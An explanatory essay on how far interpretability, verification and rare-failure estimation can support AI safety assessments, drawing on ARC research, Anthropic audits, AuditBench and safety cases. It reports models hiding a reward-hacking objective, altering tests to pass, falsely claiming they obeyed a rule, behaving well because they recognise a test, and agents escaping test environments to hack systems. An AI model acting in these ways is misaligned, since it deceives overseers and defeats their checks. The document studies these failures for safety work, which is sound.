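Developers could try to separate a model's factual knowledge from the algorithm that uses it, and verify the algorithm alone. For example, programmers can prove that a route planner finds the shortest path on any map. But the proof doesn't show that the map is accurate, so the route may cross a collapsed bridge. With an AI medical assistant, much of the danger lies in wrong facts and in poor judgement about which facts apply to a patient. A proof about the lookup code wouldn't rule out either problem.

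### Defining harm

Even a perfect extraction would not provide the specification needed to verify the code, because knowing what a network computes doesn't tell us what it should compute. Specifications are easy to get wrong even for simple programs. If the only requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the requirement that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would need a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Interpretability might provide one, but the guarantee would be no more reliable than the reading. A developer could also train a network to recognise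 harm and use its output in the specification, but the proof would then depend on another network that nobody understands. A simpler measure that usually tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises for that measure.

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that anyone could prove in advance that a realistic, generally intelligent system would stay close to a goal such as treating humans safely.

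Supporters of the approach reply that developers can start with properties that are easier to define. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest proving that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. Dalrymple and colleagues give the examples of DNA synthesisers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in a permitted place or for a limited time. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. Engineers can define a collision in terms of positions and speeds, even though nobody can define mathematically which camera images contain a pedestrian.

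These guarantees would be valuable, but each covers only what is in its specification. A synthesiser proven to reject every pathogen on a list might still make one that isn't on it. Most of these proofs also require little interpretability, because they are about the login system, the synthesiser or the chip, and would hold whichever network gave the instructions.

Another reply is to verify narrow components of a network. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did this for a circuit that closes quotation marks in a model the size of GPT-2 small. The specification required the closing mark to match the opening one, single or double, on 1,280 fixed prompts. Running the model on every prompt would be enough to check those choices, but an automated solver also proved that changing the final activations by up to a small, stated amount would not alter any of them.

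To get this result, Somani had to remove the model's normalisation layers, replace attention heads in the circuit with short programs and adjust how the programs' outputs feed into the rest of the model. In an earlier experiment on a tiny model, ordinary retraining after such a replacement restored performance, but the model did this by learning to bypass the new program. A proof about that program would have been of little use, because the model could do the task without it. A similar circuit for matching brackets was exact only when it included all 144 attention heads. Somani concludes that, at this scale, "we must build the object we can verify".

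### Proofs written by AI

In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the two hardest steps were writing the code and proving it correct. People had verified an entire operating-system kernel, but only with enormous effort. The best AI prover that Tegmark and Omohundro cited could prove 82.6% of the theorems in one mathematical library. AI systems have since written computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics, so proving a clearly stated property of extracted code should become much easier.

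Software for stating such properties is improving too. A proof about a network may not apply to the program that runs it, for instance because computers round numbers. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that uses a single definition of a network both to run it and to prove theorems about it.

AI systems are also beginning to read weights directly. *Weight Oracles* (2026) describes a language model that learned to simulate unseen transformers from their weights with 99% accuracy. But these transformers had activations only 8 or 16 numbers wide, and ordinary code did the nonlinear steps. Simulating a network is also much easier than rewriting it as a readable program.

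Better provers do not solve the specification problem. A mathematical conjecture already has an exact statement, but "this assistant does no harm" must first be translated into one. If an AI system's translation is too weak, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong claim. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI systems to help here too, by proposing specifications, criticising them and finding cases where two candidates disagree. People would still have to decide which candidate is right in each case.

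## Can understanding give estimates of rare failures without proof?

Because worst-case proofs give loose bounds, Gross and colleagues suggested estimating how a network's small errors typically combine. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, has pursued a similar idea since 2022. Its researchers want to estimate from a network's structure how often it will fail, even when they cannot prove the estimate and the failure is too rare to show up in tests.

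A million tests have only about a one in a thousand chance of catching a failure that occurs once in a billion answers. If the model passed every test, the 3/n rule would put its failure rate below 3 in a million. But with a failure rate of one in a billion, a model that gives a billion answers a day would still fail about once a day.

### Assuming independence until shown otherwise

When mathematicians cannot calculate the chance that two things are both true, and know of no connection between them, they commonly multiply the separate chances and revise the estimate if someone later finds a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call this default the presumption of independence (*Formalizing the presumption of independence*, 2022). They use "heuristic argument" to mean a chain of ordinary deduction that also uses this default.

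They illustrate this with twin primes, which are prime numbers two apart, such as 11 and 13. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range has about a 7.8% chance of being prime. If x and x + 2 were prime independently of each other, there would be about 6,160 pairs. But when x is a prime above 2, x + 2 must be odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on partly offset this, so the final estimate is about 32% higher, at roughly 8,140, compared with a true count of 8,169.

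The same reasoning also predicts about 6,160 pairs of primes that differ by one. The only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Leaving out this one connection made the estimate thousands of times too high.

For rare failures, the more dangerous mistake is to make the estimate too low. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) imagines a model whose output is catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which holds for one input in a million. If they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs, while measuring the three conditions separately would take about 3 million. The answer changes enormously if the conditions are connected:

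| Connection between the conditions | Probability of failure | Expected failures at a billion answers a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻¹⁸ | one in 2.7 million years |
| The second holds in 1% of cases where the first does | 10⁻¹⁴ | one in 270 years |
| Two always occur together | 10⁻¹² | one in 2.7 years |
| All three always occur together | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 a day |

In every row, each condition still holds for one input in a million, so measuring the conditions separately would not reveal the connection between them. Researchers would have to find it in the network or in the data.

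Mathematicians judge such arguments by intuition, and ARC wants a program that can judge them too. This program, called a heuristic estimator, would take a quantity and a set of arguments about it and return a best guess of its value. Among other things, its estimates should be consistent with anything that has been proved and should not change when an argument is repeated. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator that met all their requirements. A very simple one treats every gate in a logic circuit as independent. For one circuit with three inputs, it estimated a 30/64 chance that the output is 1. The correct value is 2/8, and the estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input and so are not independent.

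### Rare outputs of small transformers

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares ways of estimating low probabilities in transformers with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton generated eight kinds of random prompts, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently. They then estimated how often a particular unlikely token would be the model's top choice for the next one.

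To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind. They kept target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so random sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which means finding prompts that favour the rare output, testing many of them and correcting for having chosen them. If a prompt x has probability p(x) in normal use and q(x) in the test, each occurrence of the output counts as p(x)/q(x). Suppose an output requires a word that normally appears in one prompt in a million. Researchers could put the word in half of their test prompts. If a tenth of the prompts containing the word produce the output, its probability in normal use is one in 10 million.

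The other two methods use activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding a prompt that triggers the output. The better of them records the model's final activations on ordinary prompts and splits each into two uncorrelated parts. It then assumes the parts are independent, so it can combine the first part of any activation with the second part of any other. The 65,536 recorded activations give about 4.3 billion combinations, and the method calculates what share would produce the target token.

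In this test, both kinds of method beat random sampling, but importance sampling, which searches for triggers, did better than extrapolating from the model's internals. The simpler extrapolation method, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, barely beat guessing the same number every time.

A search can still fail where a heuristic argument succeeds. Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the 256 bits as coin flips gives that hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. A model might likewise misbehave only on triggers that no search could find. Wu and Hilton point out that training a model to lower a search-based estimate is essentially adversarial training, in which developers find inputs that cause bad behaviour and train on them.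 Training a model to lower an estimate based on activations could give developers a new way to remove rare failures.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) objects to how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. An assessor would not know those probabilities for the failures that matter most. The 2026 paper estimates the probability of a rare output by dividing the route to it into less rare stages and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Six stages with a probability of one in ten each, for example, give one in a million. This is still sampling, only more efficient, and it doesn't explain why the output occurs.

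### Estimates without sampling

In 2025, ARC adopted a more specific goal, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that for any kind of network, given a suitable explanation of the network's structure, some "mechanistic" calculation can estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling can with the same computation. ARC expects a method that always matches sampling to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because they have so much structure.

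In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), Michael Winer of ARC describes a mechanistic method as one that never assumes untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, and an argument about its structure suggests that its average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that researchers try. Random sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ until someone found a structural reason for the other inputs to give 1 as well. This caution would be useful against a deceptively aligned model.

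ARC doesn't expect people to understand the explanations. An algorithm would use them to calculate the estimate, so an explanation could be as large as the network and just as unreadable. This avoids the objection that nobody could hold a faithful explanation of a large model in mind, but an assessor would get only an estimate, without design-level understanding.

The main result so far is for networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies such networks when their inputs are random numbers that follow a bell curve. If a unit's total input has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit replaces negative numbers with zero, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Averaging 10,000 random samples would typically miss this by about 0.006.

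Later layers are harder because units that receive the same inputs have correlated outputs. The researchers therefore track statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones measure how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from the previous layer's, without running the network on any input. Tracking higher orders captures more of the statistical dependence between units but takes more computation.

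The networks had up to 256 units per layer. With four hidden layers, or about 330,000 weights, the best versions of the method needed roughly 10 to 100 times less computation than sampling for the same accuracy. With two hidden layers, they needed about 1,000 times less. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The researchers proved that, for a fixed depth, the method outperforms sampling once the layers are wide enough, though the proof assumes simpler activation functions than the experiments used.

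The advantage was larger for rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples. The typical error was below 30% for probabilities of about one in 570,000, and the method beat every alternative they tried for probabilities down to about one in 50 million. These comparisons count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* notes that the method often takes longer to run than sampling, because the researchers did not try to optimise it for the hardware.

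A network with random weights has not learned anything, so nobody would deploy one. ARC calls this result part of a "base case" and hopes to extend it step by step to trained networks, where particular high-order connections that the current method ignores may matter a great deal. In 2025, it reported substantial but incomplete progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training had changed only the second set of weights. In 2026, ARC launched a public contest with at least $100,000 in prizes, which also concerns random networks, and the contest page on AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as "remarkably hard".

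In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) wrote that nobody could analyse GPT-5.6's mechanisms to predict how often it would solve simple maths problems, although anyone could measure this by running it. Christiano, who had just become ARC's executive director, gave the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan requires that finding an explanation of a network is not much harder than training it, which he considers less likely than not.

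ARC wants to build the explanation during training. Winer gives a reason from cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. If a network's weights could hide its structure in the same way, an auditor who received only the finished model might never recover it. Developers would then have to record the explanation as they trained. ARC would accept a method that doubled the computation for training.

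### Flagging unusual reasons

ARC also hopes to use explanations to check individual outputs, an idea called mechanistic anomaly detection. Suppose a coding model has passed its tests on thousands of trusted tasks because it repaired the code. On the next task, it passes by altering the tests. The result looks just as good, but the explanation from the trusted tasks doesn't account for it, so the detector would flag it.

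A probe for deception needs labelled examples of deception, whereas an anomaly detector would need only trusted outputs and an explanation of why they were good. In principle, the detector could therefore catch a kind of cheating that nobody had thought of. But Winer wrote that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that ARC had mostly deprioritized it.

False alarms could also make it useless. Hilton named them among his main concerns in a reply to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), a critique by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi. A model that solves a problem by a new but legitimate method is also doing something unusual, so a detector might flag it. If a detector wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 1,000, and the model misbehaved once in a million answers, people would have to check about 1,000 false alarms for every real case.

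### Whether an assessor could rely on the estimate

A heuristic estimate has no guaranteed margin of error. Its probabilities reflect chance, but not the possibility that someone has missed a connection. Christiano and colleagues show that even a valid argument can make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each 1 or −1, and the original estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is 1 raises the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so the original estimate was closer.

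They add that someone who looks for misleading arguments will usually find them. A developer seeking approval has an incentive to look for arguments that make failure seem rare. In a compact proof, a mistaken explanation can only weaken the guarantee, but in a heuristic estimate it can make a failure look millions of times rarer than it is. ARC doesn't require its estimator to verify the explanation, because some facts about how training selected the weights may have no short proof. Wu and colleagues proved a theorem about the average error over randomly drawn networks, but it gives no bound on the error for a particular trained network.

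An assessor could compare the estimates with test results for failures common enough to measure. If a method was accurate for hundreds of failures with probabilities around one in 10,000, that would be some reason to trust it. But relying on it for failures with probabilities around one in a billion would still mean assuming that no new connection matters for failures that rare. The guidance for airborne software rejected earlier methods of predicting reliability for lack of confidence in them, and ARC's methods have no record yet on trained models of practical size.

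The estimate also depends on which inputs the model will receive, and nobody has a mathematical description of what users will type. Winer accepts that researchers have to learn about inputs from samples, but argues that this is safer than judging the model from samples, because training may have shaped the model to fool its testers, whereas nobody has optimised nature to fool them. This argument is weaker when users are hostile. If a model fails only when a prompt combines three rare properties, someone who discovers this can put all three in every prompt.

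Hilton agreed with Matolcsi that ARC cannot avoid this problem in any realistic application, because realistic models learn from real-world data. Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had become clearer. ARC now aims to explain everything that follows from computation alone, and to separately learn the simplest facts about the data that account for the rest. ARC has done little work on this part.

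Some triggers are so unlikely that even an accurate estimate would help little. A model might behave well until it reads the prime factors of a 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. The probability of this failure would be practically zero under any input distribution that researchers could write down today, and training the model to reduce the estimate would probably leave the trigger in place. But the model would fail as soon as someone published the factors.

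Finally, the estimator needs a precise definition of failure, just as a proof does. Wu and Hilton suggest using another model as the judge. For example, an output could count as buggy code if GPT-4 flags a bug in it. But if the model being tested learned to produce failures that the judge misses, the estimated failure rate would fall even though the model had become no safer.

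## What has interpretability added to real safety assessments?

Developers have started to use interpretability in safety assessments without waiting for proofs or estimates of failure rates. Most of the published cases come from Anthropic's audits, in which researchers check a model for dangerous tendencies, usually before its release. The company reports the results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods can deal with the most important failures that behavioural tests miss. The audits give some evidence on this if one compares each result with what a simpler method would have found.

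### An objective planted on purpose

Audits of ordinary models are hard to judge because nobody knows what the auditors should have found. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by training a model to pursue a hidden objective, then having four teams of researchers look for it without knowing what it was. They published the exercise in March 2025 as *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

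The objective was to please reward models, the networks that score a language model's answers during training. The model, a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku, had learned to exploit their mistakes. Its training data included invented documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 such mistakes, such as favoring chocolate in recipes and marking down advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them and conceal that it was doing so. The model also exploited mistakes it had only read about, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits.

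Three of the four teams found the model's objective. They had access to its weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the data. The fourth team could only prompt the model and didn't find the objective. The exercise doesn't show how much of this difference was due to interpretability, because the training data described the biases outright.

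Later experiments used AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that agents in one earlier study succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with an SAE whose training data left out the invented documents. They worry that using an SAE may amount to a complicated way of searching for incriminating text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the audit in 2026 with natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into text. They trained both the autoencoder and a new SAE on general text without the invented documents. The auditor was an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it lacked information about the original exercise. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model had learned about reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon.

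Some agents managed this without any training data, using only the autoencoder and conversations with the model. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then found this labelled as a known reward-model bias in descriptions of the model's activations. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected the model's odd habits, and it didn't reliably help agents in any version of the test.

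In one version, agents could search only the data from the first stage of training. They often ran a text search for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so the autoencoder gave no benefit. When agents had the data from every stage, they mostly searched the later stages, where they expected the cause to be, and the autoencoder did help. However, it didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

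The result also depended on which layer the autoencoder was trained on. The researchers used a layer just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained on a later layer yielded references to individual biases but never to the reward model. Auditors of an unfamiliar model would have no earlier work to guide them and might choose the wrong layer.

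### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave well in a safety test because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness, and it became a practical problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The model scored 0% for misaligned behaviour in tests, but it sometimes wrote that it thought it was being tested.

To test whether the model's recognition that it was being tested explained its score, Anthropic's researchers steered its activations to suppress that recognition. The model then misbehaved in about 8% of cases. A black-box method, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, could have counted how often the model mentioned being tested, but could not have suppressed the recognition without changing the test.

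The researchers got the steering vector by taking the difference between the model's activations on prompts that suggested a test and its activations on similar prompts that did not. An SAE is most useful when researchers don't know what they are looking for. Here they already had a concept in mind and could write examples with and without it. An SAE might have split the concept over several features or missed part of it. SAEs did help elsewhere in the audit, by showing that features for fake or suspicious content had grown stronger on such tests during training.

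The experiment showed that the score of 0% was poor evidence of safety. The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in normal use, because the tests are deliberately extreme and the steering may have weakened the model's caution along with its suspicion.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, did not express in its responses. They used the autoencoder to describe the activations at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript, across 16 evaluations. A second model classified a transcript as showing awareness if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. In ten of the evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts were classified this way, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in writing.

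Because one hit among 50 descriptions is enough to flag a transcript, the rule is prone to false alarms. If the second model wrongly flagged one description in a thousand, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. The researchers therefore applied it to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using the company's coding tool, and it flagged two, both about designing evaluations. They took this 4% as an approximate noise level, but with so few transcripts the true rate could be as high as about 14%.

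The measure changed in the expected direction. When the researchers steered the model towards believing it was in a test, measured awareness rose in all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they steered the other way. They also had a model rewrite test questions as ordinary requests. For example, it turned an exam question about an unknown compound into a message from a chemist who had just made it. Measured awareness then fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be due to chance.

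The measure also missed clear cases. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to have it replaced and that he is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. The descriptions revealed suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it in writing, even when the researchers read activations right next to such a remark. They recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is in a test.

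The researchers acknowledge that a simpler method might also work, such as asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test. But thinking about the question could make the model suspect a test when it hadn't before, and a deceptive model could lie.

### Evaluation awareness in the system cards

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview included a section of "white-box" analyses, which use a model's internals. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary, these analyses indicated that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural audit, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

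Anthropic has since used a stricter measure. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice. By this measure, awareness affected 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures from the system card. The Mythos 5.2 figure is also relevant to Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

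cheema objects that the card offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. The model might have behaved just as well without it, or much worse. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment is valuable because it addressed this question directly, by suppressing the awareness and counting what happened.

Even without such an experiment, the 43% weakens the evidence from the audit. Suppose an audit of 1,000 transcripts finds no serious misbehaviour. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious misbehaviour on such scenarios is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. Excluding 430 transcripts in which awareness shaped the model's choices raises the bound for the rest to about 0.5%. The loss of evidence is small only if the remaining 570 are typical, and they may not be. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Mythos Preview wrote its clearest suspicions mainly in the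 most extreme scenarios, such as one in which a misaligned AI has stolen the model, or in scenarios that hinted at testing. The excluded transcripts may therefore be the most informative about dangerous situations.

These scores also depend on a judge's interpretation. Anthropic could measure what the interpretability tools contribute by having the same judge score the transcripts without the tools and counting how many scores change.

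### Tracing strange behaviour to a cause

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five such transcripts with the autoencoder. Its descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before the model switched to it, and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

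The model seemed fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and later found such examples. A search of the training data could have found them without interpretability, but the researchers knew what to look for from the descriptions. This may be the most convincing published case, because the training data independently confirmed the explanation.

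The autoencoder also helped explain why Opus 4.6 had reported 491 when the rigged tool returned 492. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, not in the text leading up to it. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive the user.

Internal evidence made an innocent-looking detail from Mythos Preview's training more worrying. The model had to complete a task without using macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. Its written output did not explain the line, but the autoencoder's descriptions referred to misleading whoever graded the work. A reader could have caught the false statement by comparing the program with the instructions. The descriptions also suggested a motive, which matters for deciding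 whether to fix one training task or worry about the model more generally.

Anthropic also used SAEs on Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, another unofficial summary of the card, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Researchers estimated which features causally affected the model's actions. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes still took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Anthropic also reported that interpretability indicated the model was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

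If that is right, better instructions about what is forbidden may not be enough to stop such actions. But a feature for wrongdoing may show only that the model recognises the action as one people disapprove of, not that this recognition affects what it does next.

### When simpler tools do better

The clearest evidence against SAEs as a practical safety tool came from Google DeepMind in March 2025. Its interpretability team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including types of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) that were not in the detectors' training data. The team hoped that SAE features would work better on unfamiliar prompts than a detector that might rely on accidental patterns in its training data.

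Instead, an ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A detector based on a single SAE feature couldn't fully fit even the training examples. One based on about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Retraining the SAEs on conversations closed about half the gap to the probe.

Researchers elsewhere had reached a similar conclusion a month earlier, after comparing probes with and without SAEs on more than 100 datasets. SAEs gave no consistent advantage, even in conditions that should have favoured them, such as scarce or wrongly labelled data.

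These results count against using SAEs as detectors but not against reading a model's activations, since linear probes also read them. But probes are no help with problems that auditors haven't thought of. The DeepMind team found that SAEs were still useful for exploring data, for instance by exposing accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples in a dataset.

*AuditBench*, a 2026 benchmark from Anthropic researchers and others, tested whether interpretability helps find unknown problems. It has 56 models, each trained with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and the models don't admit to these behaviours when asked. An AI agent investigated each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read activations gave the agent no clear gain overall. Some of them had produced accurate evidence when the researchers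 tested them alone, but the agent did not turn it into more correct findings. The agent did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts.

The successful audits with natural language autoencoders seem to conflict with this, but they all concerned one model with a hidden objective that it had learned about from invented documents. In *AuditBench*, models that had learned their behaviour from documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of the behaviour, so the autoencoders may have had a relatively easy target. They may also be better tools, and running them on all 56 models would help to settle this.

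### The cybersecurity incidents of 2026

Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation are told to break into computers, so investigators need to know whether the agent realised it had left the exercise. If it mistook a real company's server for part of the test, the developer needs better isolation and clearer instructions. Attacking a server it knew was real would be a much more serious problem.

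The record of an agent's commands may be the same in both cases, and its written reasoning may not mention the question. Internal evidence could help here. The relevant questions are whether the model thinks it is in a test and whether it recognises an action as wrong, and Anthropic's audits already try to answer both from activations. Such evidence would also have the same weaknesses as those audits. A tool can't establish that an agent never suspected anything if it misses a suspicion right next to the sentence where the model states it.

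The incidents themselves had the clearest effect on Anthropic's assessment. In its September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures. Its audits had already included white-box analyses for months, but these had not prevented the earlier rating of "very low".

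There is also no fixed rule for turning internal evidence into a rating. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was still low for the next models, but described such marginal judgments as ultimately "a function of vibes". The company gathers a lot of data and then decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

### Goodfire at OpenAI

Outside researchers can test a commercial model's answers, but they usually can't read its activations, so they can't check most of the internal evidence in a system card. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI took a step towards changing this for its own models by naming four organisations whose staff would work inside the company as "embedded assessors". One is Goodfire, an interpretability company. The other three, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce, evaluate AI systems.

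According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors will evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems, each within an agreed scope. They publish their findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Redaction matters particularly for interpretability, because a convincing account of a mechanism may have to describe the model's architecture or training.

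The terms of embedded assessments differ between organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, who may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine their own alignment or control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture behaviour such as deception.

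OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it does not meet the promise, but praised the choice of partners and was glad that the company had acted voluntarily.

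Goodfire's independence needs particular attention because The Information reported that OpenAI had discussed acquiring the company or partnering with it. OpenAI's rules for the programme cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. An assessor relying on Goodfire's findings would want to know whether the talks continued while Goodfire's staff did the work.

### What a clean result would mean

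An auditor needs only one well-supported example to show that a model has a problem. The malformed training data explained why Opus 4.6 changed language, and Sonnet 4.5's behaviour under steering was enough to show that its perfect score could not be taken at face value. The researchers did not need to understand most of either model to reach these findings.

A claim that a model has no hidden objective depends on how often the auditors would have found one. Suppose that before the audit there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden objective, and that auditors find such objectives 75% of the time, as in the 2025 exercise. If they find nothing, the chance falls to

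(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

This would be useful evidence if the 75% were right, but three successes among four teams are also compatible with a true rate of about 20%. At that rate, a clean audit would reduce the chance only from 10% to about 8%.

The teams in the exercise also had advantages that real auditors may lack. They knew the model was suspect, and its training data described the objective. If an objective arose during training without being planted, the data might not describe it, and a model that could recognise an audit might hide its objective better. *AuditBench* measures how often tools miss many kinds of planted problems, but a safety claim about a new model also has to cover problems that nobody has thought to plant.

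## How much can partial understanding count for in a safety case?

In a safety case, a clean audit is one piece of evidence among many, and the developer has to explain how all the evidence together shows that the system is acceptably safe. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

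### How a safety case is built

The developer first decides which parts of the world count as the system. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that too narrow a boundary leaves out risks the developer is responsible for, while too wide a boundary makes the developer answer for things it cannot control. For a coding agent, the system might include the model, the software that runs its commands and the monitor that checks its work, but not the customer's servers. The developer then states the operating conditions the case covers. Long adds that safety engineers usually consider only intended use, which is too narrow for a chatbot that people will try to trick.

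The argument itself is a tree. At the top is a claim such as "this agent will not cause a catastrophe in this deployment". It rests on narrower claims, and those rest on evidence. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss four kinds of argument for the top claim:

- **Inability:** the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- **Control:** the measures around the model would stop it.
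- **Trustworthiness:** the model could cause a catastrophe but will not.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the model to be safe.

Internal evidence could support any of these arguments. It might show that a model is hiding an ability during tests, or a probe on the model's activations might be one of the control measures. Internal evidence matters most for arguments from trustworthiness, because a model that recognises a test may behave well for the wrong reasons.

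Anthropic has committed to preparing an "affirmative case" once its models pass a capability threshold. It says the case will identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse sketched three possible arguments against sabotage by such a model, based on mechanistic interpretability, control, and an analysis of the model's incentives. *Anthropic three sketches of ASL 4 safety case components* quotes his warning that none of them "fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk".

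An argument from interpretability has to go roughly as follows:

1. A model that plans sabotage must represent the plan somewhere in its activations.
2. The available tools would detect such a representation.
3. The tools found none on inputs like those the model will receive in use.
4. The model is therefore unlikely to commit sabotage.

The first premise is plausible for sabotage that takes planning, but less so for a harmful habit that training has made automatic. Developers can gather evidence for the third premise by running the tools on enough transcripts. The second premise is the hardest to support, and without it, finding no problem provides very little assurance.

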